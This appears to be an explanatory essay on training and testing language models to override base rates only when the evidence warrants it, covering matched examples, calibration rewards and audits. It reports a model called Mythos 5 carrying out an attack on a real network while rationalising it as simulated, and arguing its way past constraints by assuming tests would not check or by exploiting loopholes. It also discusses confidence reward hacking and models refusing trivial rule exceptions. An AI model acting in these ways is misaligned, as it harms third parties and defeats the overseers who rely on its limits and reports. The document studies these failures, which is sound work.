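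That pattern is the best evidence for the third explanation, that the drive to finish the task distorted the models' reasoning. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. When the internal research model could end the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that the attack happened partly because the model had an impossible task and no permitted way to give up. Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but adding environments that teach appropriate limits reduced the biased reasoning.

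A less purposeful version of this explanation is that a model tends to continue whatever it has been doing. The fading effect of the scope reminder fits both versions. Tools for reading Mythos 5's internal states picked up signs that the internet was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated, but these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

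The last possible explanation is that Mythos 5 didn't care whether its surroundings were real, but a completely indifferent model would not have abandoned the upload after one plain sentence or looked for a simulated alternative. There is some evidence of indifference. Mythos 5 remarked five times that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real, though never while considering a harmful action, and it never systematically tested whether they were.

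Partial indifference fits better. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 behaved as if it should stop only when it was almost certain that the target was real. A 95% threshold for stopping would make sense if abandoning an exercise were 19 times as bad as attacking a stranger's system, but the attack is actually worse. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when challenged, it lowered this to 1–2% or less. At 5%, it should have stopped if a real attack was more than 19 times as bad as an unfinished exercise, and at 1%, if it was more than 99 times as bad. Publishing malicious software publicly easily meets the first condition and probably the second, so the model should have stopped even on its own mistaken estimate.

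## Training a model to override only when it should

Warnings and instructions only partly fix how models treat exceptions. A warning about altered pictures barely improved counting, and Mythos 5 continued its attack after 16 clarifications. Developers can also train a model on cases that call for an override and cases that don't, but a mistake in choosing those cases or deciding what to reward can make the model's judgement worse.

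### A set of matched examples

A model trained only on broken-leg cases can get them all right by learning to predict that a person will stay home whenever an injury is mentioned. Matched pairs prevent this because the two cases differ in only one detail, so only that detail can explain why their correct answers differ.

Here is a full set for Professor X. Every example opens with the same text:

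*Professor X goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. One professor in 1,000 has a broken leg, and someone with a broken leg goes 1% of the time. Anyone who reports on broken legs reports 99% of the real ones. A friend will bring him dinner if his leg is broken. A wasted trip costs 1, and leaving him hungry with a broken leg costs 20. Nobody can reach him by telephone. It is Friday.*

Each example then adds one ending and asks how likely he is to go to the cinema and whether the friend should set out.

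| Ending | Chance he goes | Should the friend set out? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no other news. | 90% | No | The usual case |
| His doctor says he has broken his leg. The doctor wrongly reports this for 1 healthy professor in 100,000. | 2% | Yes | A decisive detail |
| His doctor says that his brother in Australia broke a leg falling off a camel. | 90% | No | A striking but irrelevant detail |
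| A stranger emails that he has broken his leg. Such emails wrongly report this for 1 healthy professor in 100. | 82% | Yes | The same claim from an unreliable source |
| The cinema's website says it is closed tonight. Such notices are right 99% of the time. | 1% | No | A dull but decisive detail |

A model that reacts to injuries, doctors or vivid stories will get at least one of these cases wrong. The stranger's email also tests whether the model decides what to believe separately from what to do.

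The set needs many variants. In some, the doctor should be careless and the stranger reliable, or the model may learn to trust job titles instead of error rates. Developers can produce such variants with little work by using a generator like the one Shao and colleagues built for their puzzles. That generator shuffles the source labels, the senders and the order of the reports, and a short program computes the exact answer to each puzzle. Realistic cases take more work, because nobody can compute the right probability and the developer has to find out what happened.

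### The share of exceptions

Rare exceptions have little influence on ordinary training. In the earlier example, ignoring broken legs worsened the forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0004 per evening, so training on typical evenings would do little to teach a model about them. Developers therefore add more exceptions. With simple matched pairs, half the training cases are exceptions.

A model can override the base rate too often if exceptions are more common in its training set than in use. Suppose a cue is 50 times as common in exceptions as in ordinary cases. If half the training cases are exceptions, the odds of an exception given the cue are 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. If only 1 case in 100 is an exception when people use the model, the odds are 50 to 99, or 34%. The model has learned the right likelihood ratio but combines it with the base rate of its training set.

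Among 10,000 real cases, 100 would be exceptions. If the cue appears in half of the exceptions and in 1% of the 9,900 ordinary cases, it appears in 50 exceptions and 99 ordinary cases. A model that acts on the 98% figure will override in all 149 and be wrong in 99 of them.

One remedy is to train on realistic proportions. This is simple but needs a lot of data. If one evening in 2,000 involves a broken leg, a set of 10,000 evenings would include about five broken legs.

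Another option is to keep the balanced set and give each ordinary case 99 times the weight of each exception, which brings the odds back to 50 to 99. The weakness is that the model's estimate then depends heavily on very few cases, since only about five of the 500 ordinary cases in a balanced set of 1,000 contain the cue.

The developer can also state the base rate in each task and vary it from task to task. The same cue should lead to a 98% probability of an exception when the stated rate is 1 in 2, 34% when it is 1 in 100, and 5% when it is 1 in 1,000. The model has to use the stated rate because no single rate fits all the tasks. This method works best with matched sets, but the answers must agree with the rates. If the developer scores the model on what happened, only 1 in 100 of the tasks that state a rate of 1 in 100 should be exceptions. If the developer scores it against a computed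 probability, as in the Professor X set, the mix of examples matters much less.

A model can't be told the base rate when nobody knows it, so in use it will often have to rely on the rate it learned in training. It therefore makes sense to finish training on cases in realistic proportions, even if earlier stages used a balanced mix.

### Imitating an ideal reasoner

When a program can compute the best answer from the available evidence, a developer can train a model to copy the program. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user preferred. The 624 simulated users each have fixed preferences, which the assistant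 has to infer from their choices.

The researchers wrote a Bayesian assistant that starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely and updates after every choice. They trained one copy of each language model on this assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in the early rounds, and another copy on those of an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table shows accuracy in the final round, where random guessing would score 33%.

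| Model and task | Before training | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian assistant itself scored 81% on flights. None of the models had trained on hotels or shopping, so part of the skill carried over to new tasks.

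The Bayesian assistant is often wrong, but it works better as a teacher than the oracle, which is always right, because the oracle's early answers depend on preferences that the model has had no chance to learn. If a user has chosen one flight that was both cheap and short, nobody can tell which feature mattered, yet the oracle's next recommendation is correct. The Bayesian assistant's guess follows from the evidence, so the model can learn to infer it. Likewise, in cases like the stranger's email about Professor X, an oracle would answer "broken" about 9% of the time and "not broken" the rest, for no reason the model could detect, while a Bayesian teacher would give the same sensible answer every time.

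In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the two kinds of training had changed inside the models. They found that the Bayesian-trained Gemma agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time and the oracle-trained one 69%. The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it was wrong, it gave the ideal reasoner's second choice an average probability of 52% and the worst choice 17%. The oracle-trained model's averages were 48% and 26%.

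The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the internal states of both models, and the Bayesian-trained model's estimates were more accurate. Transplanting them into the oracle-trained model improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-trained model's. So the oracle-trained model had less accurate estimates and also used them less well. The second problem resembles the case of Mythos 5, which could recognise most signs of a real network but did not act on them, although booking flights is a far simpler task.

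Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on 500 real people, and the share of exceptions to the base rate seems to have affected the results. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, says that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a good guess about real people, but the simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. The Bayesian-trained models improved over the rounds and beat the untrained ones in at least some model families. But nothing in their training encouraged them to keep a useful base rate they had already learned.

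### Rewarding honest probabilities

Most training on reasoning problems uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

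reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose the model sees the cue from the last calculation. The answer "exception" is then right 34% of the time, and "usual" is right 66% of the time.

| Answer and stated confidence | Average reward, correctness only | Average reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| "Usual", 66% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| "Usual", 100% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
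| "Exception", 34% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| "Exception", 98% | 0.34 | −0.29 |

The first reward favours the right answer but ignores the stated confidence. With the Brier term, the model does best by choosing the more probable answer and stating its true chance of being right. For any answer that is right with probability p, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model never gains by choosing a less probable answer.

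This can fail if the developer changes the formula. With the Brier term alone, a model can earn the maximum reward of zero by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, since it is then perfectly calibrated. Doubling the Brier term causes a milder version of the problem. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the best answer is right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on hard questions a deliberate mistake earns a higher reward. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty raises that threshold to about 65%.

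Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can happen on practical datasets. They also find that, to rule it out, the reward for any given answer must be highest when the model reports its honest confidence, and answers that are more likely to be right must earn more. Some rewards that meet both conditions still penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, and models trained on them tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

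Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. Training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy. Adding the Brier term cut the gap to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 with the Brier term. These are averages over all questions, so a model can improve them without getting better at rare exceptions.

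A model that gives better probabilities doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on tables of data, hail forecasts and clinical notes, using nine ratios for how serious one type of error was relative to the other. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but had a much smaller effect on decisions made in a separate conversation. When the training rewarded good decisions instead, the decisions improved but the probabilities hardly changed, which suggests that the model had learned to choose actions directly from the evidence.

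Splitting the training examples evenly between the two tasks improved performance on both. The gains held whether or not the model could see its own stated probability when it decided, and they carried over to decisions where deferring was a third option. This is a good reason to have the model give a probability as well as a decision in the Professor X examples.

### Rewarding attention to the evidence

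A model can reach a correct answer while ignoring the evidence, and a reward for the answer alone will reinforce that. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, therefore reward the written reasoning as well. Their reward is the average of three scores:

- correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- coverage, the share of the details in the prompt that the reasoning addresses
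- direction, which is 1 for reasoning from the evidence to an explanation, 0 for assuming an explanation and working back to the evidence, and 0.5 for a mixture

A second language model assigns the last two scores. For example, a response that reaches the right answer, addresses two of four details and mixes the two directions earns (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67.

The coverage reward should make a model less likely to miss the decisive evidence, as GPT-5 did in over a third of its mistakes on altered medical cases. The direction reward should discourage another error described earlier, in which a model decides that it is in a simulation and then fits each new fact to that belief.

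Salimi and colleagues trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 kinds of task that were not in the training set. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher than before training and 2.7 points higher than versions trained on correctness alone. In the task closest to handling exceptions, the models judge whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. Average accuracy on it was 83% before training, 86% after training on correctness alone and 90% with the full reward.

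The reward also made one model more likely to consider what is usual. The researchers scored how far its reasoning combined typical frequencies with the evidence of the case. The score was 0.59 before training, 0.53 after training on correctness alone, and 0.72 after training with the full reward, although no part of the reward targeted this. An AI judge produced both these scores and the training rewards, so the model may partly have learned to write in ways that such judges score highly. The gains in accuracy are better evidence because they don't depend on the judge.

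Coverage gives a model as much credit for addressing an irrelevant detail, the brother's accident with a camel in Australia, as for addressing the broken leg. The model gets that credit whether it explains that the accident is irrelevant or uses it in its prediction. Only the correctness score distinguishes the two, so this kind of training needs many cases with irrelevant details.

### Principles, and the reasons behind decisions

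Most real exceptions have no computable answer. For these, a developer can write general principles and train the model to apply them as part of its character, meaning the habits and values it brings to every task. Anthropic's constitution contains principles of this kind, including advice to imagine everyone who might send a message. A principle about overrides might be to ask whether a detail can be checked, and to be most suspicious of an exception that would let the model finish its task. Developers can then reward the model for responses that follow the principle, or train it to imitate responses that explain how the principle applies.

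DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) argue in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* that putting a principle in the prompt is not enough. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and six degrees of departure from it. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and not to pay more than $10. When the flour cost $10.01, 92% of human respondents said they would buy it, but the models nearly always refused.

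The researchers told the models to reason from an ethical theory, such as judging actions by their consequences. GPT-4o still refused to spend the extra cent, now on the grounds that the friend might be upset. The models used the theory to give new justifications for the same decision.

Training on people's decisions worked much better. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the models refused an exception and how often people did.

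| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on 303 yes-or-no decisions per scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on decisions with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained with explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training on 50 explanations per scenario worked better for GPT-4o than training on 303 decisions without explanations, but slightly worse for Gemini. The graded cases helped the researchers check that the models hadn't simply learned to answer yes more often, since a model that had would also approve paying $25 for the flour.

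The results are weaker evidence about whether the exceptions were right. The target was the judgement of ordinary Americans recruited online, and the friend's spending limit was a rule rather than a base rate. Training on explanations does not always help. When Salimi and colleagues trained two models to imitate machine-written reasoning about their problems, average accuracy fell slightly.

Whatever principle a developer chooses, it is a mistake to judge success by how closely the model follows it. Shao and colleagues instructed models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 followed this rule almost exactly on all 744 puzzles, but the instruction worsened its probabilities on independent reports. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule on only 165 puzzles, and its probabilities improved.

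### The wrong lessons

If unusual details appear in the training set only when they change the answer, a model can do well in training but will wrongly learn that such details always matter. Training sets easily end up this way because people who write test questions seldom include a fact without a purpose. Users often mention details just because they are on their minds, and a model trained this way will try to use them.

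Training can also teach a model to yield to any confident user. In the flight task, every correction from a user is right, because users know which flight they prefer. A model that defers in the same way on facts will accept a wrong sum or an invented disease. The exception scenarios carry a similar risk. In one, a customer wants to return a torn shirt, and the prompt states as a fact that it arrived torn. A model trained only on such cases learns to be generous to honest customers but gets no examples of customers who tore the shirt themselves. The training set should include true and false claims worded with equal confidence, so that the model isn't rewarded for yielding to confidence alone.

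The most worrying thing a model can learn in training is to invent exceptions that suit the task. When a rule stands between a model and its reward, the model gains by finding a reason why the rule doesn't apply, unless something in the environment detects this. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases where the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way past it. It found them in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% later on. In 42% of these cases, the model reasoned that the tests would not check. In 13% it found a loophole, and in 19% it made up an excuse to give up. Because the overall rate did not rise during training, Anthropic doubts that its environments directly rewarded the habit.

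### Impossible tasks and the training of Mythos 5

Anthropic's main remedy is a set of training environments that teach a model to respect limits. In one type, developers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, such as requiring a permission the model does not have. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The original and altered tasks form a matched pair, and the obstacle is the detail that should change what the model does.

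Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5, but worried that they made the model lazy. The worry was reasonable, because the share of exceptions matters here too. Suppose a certain error message is 20 times as common in impossible tasks as in possible ones. If half the training tasks are impossible, a task that produces the message has a 95% chance of being impossible, and the model should stop. If only 1 task in 100 is impossible in real use, the chance is 17%, and the model should keep trying. Developers can reduce the risk by also training on the solvable originals, in realistic proportions, and rewarding the model for finishing them.

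Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the environments and another without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

After the break-ins, Anthropic also compared the released model with a version trained on more of these alignment environments. The two versions branched from the same point midway through reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested both in 12 simulated scenarios designed to encourage biased reasoning, such as arguing that publishing a malicious package is not really an attack. An AI grader scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst.

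| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Common starting point | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The rest of the released model's training lowered its score by 1.1 points, while the version with more alignment environments improved by 2.4. Anthropic now says that leaving the environments out was a mistake, and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness. The result is better evidence that leaving them out was a mistake than that they weren't a major cause of laziness, because the scenarios did not measure how readily a model abandons a task it could have finished.

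The later models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scale. Anthropic thinks its expanded alignment training may partly explain these scores, but it also repaired or removed many flawed environments in the meantime. The comparison of Mythos 5 versions is better evidence for the effect of the alignment environments, because the versions shared the first half of their training.

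## Checking that overrides are calibrated

After training a model on exceptions, a developer needs to test whether it now overrides the base rate as often as it should. Checking that its probabilities are right on average isn't enough, because exceptions are too rare to change the average much.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict whether patients will keep their appointments. For 99% of patients, the chance of attending is 90%. The other 1% have a decisive detail in their notes, such as a stay in a distant hospital, and only 2% of them attend. If the model predicts 90% for everyone, its predicted total is 9,000 of 10,000 patients, and 8,912 will come. The model is wrong by less than one percentage point overall, but by 88 points on the 100 patients with a decisive detail.

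Calibration checks reveal invented exceptions more readily than missed ones. If the model gives 100 ordinary patients a 2% chance of attending, about 90 of them will turn up. Anyone who compares its 2% predictions with the attendance records will notice, because these mistakes make up most of that small group. Missed exceptions are harder to spot among thousands of correct 90% predictions. A developer who looks only at calibration may therefore end up training the model never to override the base rate.

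### Calibration within groups

The remedy is to check calibration separately for the relevant patients. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call the general version *multicalibration*. They were worried about unfair predictions. For example, if a lender assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying, its predictions are calibrated for that community, but it will refuse loans to the most reliable members, who would have repaid them.

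A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, for every group S on the list and every probability v that the model gives:

| outcome rate among members of S who were given v − v | ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance, and the groups may overlap. The model that always answers 90% passes the check for all patients but fails it by 88 points for patients with a decisive detail.

The evaluator must be able to identify a group's members from what was known at the time of the prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. Nobody could have picked out the first city's two dry days in advance, so its mayor would be wrong to complain that the forecasts for those days were too high. The clinic's model can fairly be tested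 on patients with a hospital stay in their notes, but not on patients who did not come, because even a perfect forecaster would have given most of them a 90% chance of coming. An evaluator who collects a model's worst errors and calls them missed exceptions is also choosing cases by their outcomes.

Groups must also be large enough to measure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an upper bound on how many labelled cases their method needs. The bound is proportional to the rarity of the smallest group raised to the power 1.5, so it rises about 32-fold if that group becomes ten times rarer. Adding groups raises the bound much less, because it grows only with the logarithm of their number.

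Meehl's list of things that keep people at home was endless, so nobody can name a group for each one. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need a list. It fits decision trees to each case's features and the model's own prediction to find regions where the predictions are off, then corrects them. Meta uses it on hundreds of models, and it made the probabilities more accurate in 88.7% of more than 120 models on one of the company's platforms. To avoid fitting noise, the method does not split off regions with too little evidence, so it would probably overlook an exception with only a handful of cases.

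So it is still worth naming a group that is known to matter. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves a version of this for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. A correction based on a general numerical summary of the text can leave a bias in place if the summary misses both the bias and the group it affects. Adding an explicit label for the group fixes this. The clinic could label everyone whose notes describe something that makes attendance physically impossible, which covers both broken legs and distant hospitals.

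*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) introduced multicalibration to language models' confidence in their answers, using groups of similar prompts. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that grouping by topic can still hide large errors. They looked at computer security questions that Qwen3-8B was predicted to have a 70–80% chance of answering correctly. The average prediction was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its final answers were correct, compared with 90.6% in the other cases.

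Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They used the replies to form groups in addition to those based on topic. Their algorithm then repeatedly finds the group and confidence level with the worst error and replaces the prediction there with the actual success rate. Compared with using topics alone, adding these groups cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

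The same approach could help with overrides. An evaluator could group the cases in which a model's reasoning mentions a possible exception and then dismisses it, and check how often the exception was real. This would work even if the reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as it predicts the errors. The evaluator would need labelled cases similar to those that arise in use, and these are hardest to collect for rare exceptions.

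### Auditing the overrides

Calibration within groups tests the probabilities, but the clinic also needs to know whether acting on the overrides helps. To find out, it needs the base-rate prediction for every appointment, which it can get from a formula or by asking the model the same question without the unusual detail.

Take 1,000 appointments that the formula scores at 0.90. The formula predicts that everyone will come, and it is wrong about 100 of them. Suppose the model overrides 50 of these predictions, 30 rightly and 20 wrongly. The number of errors becomes:

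100 − 30 + 20 = 90

Overriding a yes-or-no prediction reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The same rule applied to the clinicians who reversed a formula's diagnoses. Here, 60% of the model's overrides are right, so they reduce errors.

An average can hide bad overrides among good ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 overrides are based on hospital records and 28 of those are right, while the other ten are based on a patient's irritable tone and only two are right. Without those ten overrides, errors would fall to 84. The audit should sort overrides by the kind of detail behind them and by the model's stated confidence.

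The 50% rule also assumes that both errors are equally bad. If turning away a patient who arrives is three times as bad as leaving a slot empty, the 30 right overrides prevent 30 units of harm and the 20 wrong ones cause 60, so the clinic would do better without the overrides. The share of overrides that must be right is the decision threshold from earlier, which here is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Some details improve a prediction without changing any decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of extra information equals the average loss from learning it and still keeping the original decision. If nothing the clinic could learn would lower a patient's chance of attending below the clinic's threshold, more information has no value for that decision, however much it improves the forecast.

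Shah and colleagues tested this with a model and five radiologists who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, making 25 combinations of reader and condition. With a decision threshold of 50%, the cases in which a radiologist's opinion most improved the model's probability also tended to be those in which it helped the decision most, and this held in all 25 combinations. The researchers then valued leaving a healthy patient alone five times as much as treating a sick one, which raised the threshold to 83%. Although the radiologists knew as much as before, their opinions could now change a decision in only seven of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where reader and model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision in an average of 97.4% of them.

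An audit should therefore report changes in probabilities and changes in decisions separately. The clinic cares mostly about decisions, but a model whose probabilities go to many users with different thresholds has to get both right.

Overrides that fail the audit can still contain useful information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for this by pairing cases that look nearly identical to the formula. They randomly swap the expert's two decisions within each pair, repeat this many times, and check how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones. Suppose ten pairs each contain one patient who needed hospital care and one who did not, and the doctor admitted only one patient from each pair. A doctor with no information beyond the formula's would choose the right patient in all ten pairs about once in 1,000 tries.

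Alur and colleagues used this test on emergency doctors who treated bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked. It may be best to use the judgment of such an expert, or of a model in the same position, as another input to the formula instead of as the final decision.

### A ceiling on how often overrides can be right

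Meehl's advice to overrule a formula "very, very seldom" has a mathematical counterpart, which an evaluator can apply before any outcomes are known. Suppose a class of cases succeeds at rate p, and a model overrides a share s of them, claiming that those succeed at only rate q. Let r be the success rate among the rest. Then:

p = s × q + (1 − s) × r

Since r cannot be more than 1, p is at most sq + (1 − s). Rearranging gives:

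s ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − q)

For a base rate of 0.90 and overridden cases that succeed 10% of the time, the ceiling is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. Only 100 of every 1,000 appointments are absences, and nine of every ten overrides have to be absences, so the model can override at most 111. The table gives the ceiling for other rates, and its last column shows the most cases a model can override and still be right half the time.

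| Base rate | Ceiling if overridden cases succeed 10% of the time | Ceiling if they succeed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 1.1% | 2% |

If the scores are accurate, about 10% of the appointments scored at 0.90 will be exceptions, so a model that overrides 30% of them must be wrong in most of those overrides. The clinic can work this out without knowing which patients came.

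A similar check works for probabilities. Across all the appointments scored at 0.90, the model's revised probabilities should still average 0.90, because if some patients are less likely to attend than their score suggests, the others must be slightly more likely. Suppose the model lowers the probability to 10% for 200 of 1,000 patients. To keep the average at 0.90, the other 800 would need an impossible 110% chance of attending.

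Staying below the ceiling is weak evidence of calibration, since a model could override 5% of cases at random and pass. The check also requires an accurate base rate. If a transport strike has cut attendance to 60%, many more overrides could be right, so the clinic should update its base rate before concluding that the model overrides too often.

### Tests that need no outcomes

Outcomes are an imperfect guide to judgement even when they are available. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good decision can turn out badly by chance. A sociologist who expects Professor X to stay at home with a broken leg has judged well even if he goes out on crutches. Luck averages out over thousands of cases, but few evaluators have thousands of exceptions to examine.

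Three tests avoid the problem by checking whether a model's answers change as they should when the evidence changes.

| Test | Correct reasoner | Too much weight on the prior | Too little weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Changes its answer for a decisive detail and not for an irrelevant one | Keeps the usual answer in both cases | Changes its answer in both cases |
| Vary the stated base rate and keep the evidence fixed | Log odds rise by one unit for each unit in the base rate's log odds | They rise by more than one unit | They rise by less than one unit |
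| Judge a detail alone, then in the full case | Gives the detail the same weight both times | Recognises the detail alone and explains it away in the full case | Accepts a claim in the full case that it rejects when checking it alone |

Matched pairs need controls, such as those in Zeng and Zhang's study of intensive-care patients. Adding neutral information to a patient's record never changed Qwen3-8B's estimates, and repeating known facts changed them only 3% of the time. Making the breathing measurements much worse raised the estimated risk by an average of 45 percentage points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26 points. A difference remained after the researchers allowed for how far each estimate could move. Pairs should therefore include exceptions in both directions, such as a detail that makes a patient who seemed unlikely to attend almost certain to do so.

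Qwen3-8B responded to these changes in a broadly sensible way, even though its estimates were barely better than guesses. Tests that don't compare a model's probabilities with actual outcomes can reveal inconsistent reasoning, but not whether the probabilities are accurate.

An evaluator can vary the base rate in the training example, where a cue is 50 times as common in exceptions as in ordinary cases. The correct probabilities of an exception are 98%, 34% and 5% at stated rates of 1 in 2, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A model that answers 98%, 79% and 50% is right when exceptions are common but overrides far too readily when they are rare. Plotted against the stated rates on a log-odds scale, its answers have a slope of about 0.57, where the correct slope is 1. Kawada and Kellis measured slopes of 0.20 to 0.65 when they varied the models' own priors instead of a stated rate. The stated rate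 must be a real base rate, because a correct reasoner should mostly ignore someone's earlier estimate from the same evidence.

For the third test, the evaluator shows a detail to a fresh copy of the model and asks how much more common it is in exceptions than in ordinary cases. Suppose the model estimates that a note in a patient's file is 50 times as common among people who miss appointments as among those who keep them. With prior odds of 1 to 9, this patient's chance of being absent should be about 85%. If the model gives only 30% when it reads the whole file, it has treated the ratio as about 4. Anthropic ran a simpler version of this test on Mythos 5, which recognised most signs of a real network only in isolation.

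A detail's meaning can legitimately depend on its context, as when a clinic admits only patients with a certain symptom. The evaluator should choose details whose meaning doesn't change in this way, or include the relevant context in both versions.

### How many cases are enough

In the audit of 50 overrides, 30 were right. If each override had only a 50% chance of being right, at least 30 would still be right about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of overrides that are right runs from about 45% to 74%, so the audit does not prove that the overrides help. With about 200 overrides, the clinic would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%.

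A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence of a low error rate. If a model makes an error with probability e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so after 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial, and notes that it also applies within subgroups. For overrides, the subgroup is the exceptions, so if 1% of patients have a decisive detail, the clinic needs about 30,000 appointments to observe 300 of them.

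Rewording the same few scenarios doesn't solve this. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 versions of each of ten cases, and the model's errors on versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula for overlapping reports, each set of 30 is equivalent to fewer than two independent cases, and the whole test to about 19. Even if the model gets a perfect score, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

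The number of exceptions needed to detect an error also depends on the error's size. Tax and colleagues distinguish the size of a miscalibration from the strength of the evidence for it. If a model gives 90% to five patients with decisive details and none of them comes, that is good evidence of a serious fault, because it would happen only once in 100,000 times if the 90% were correct. Detecting an error of ten percentage points would take dozens of such patients.

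Evaluators can include a larger share of exceptions in a test than occurs in real use, then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 500 exceptions and ten errors on 500 ordinary cases. The raw error rate is 11%. If exceptions make up 1% of real cases, the expected error rate in use is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%. The raw and weighted rates are both worth reporting, along with the 20% error rate on exceptions, which readers can't see from the weighted average.

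*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this method, called importance sampling, to measure very rare failures on math word problems. On versions of one problem, it estimates failure rates of 0.0254% for the open model gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In an ordinary test of 1,000 versions, each model would more likely than not have made no errors. The method saves the most testing when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of case, so it would work better for a model that always misses hospital stays than for one that errs unpredictably.

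### When the override removes the outcome

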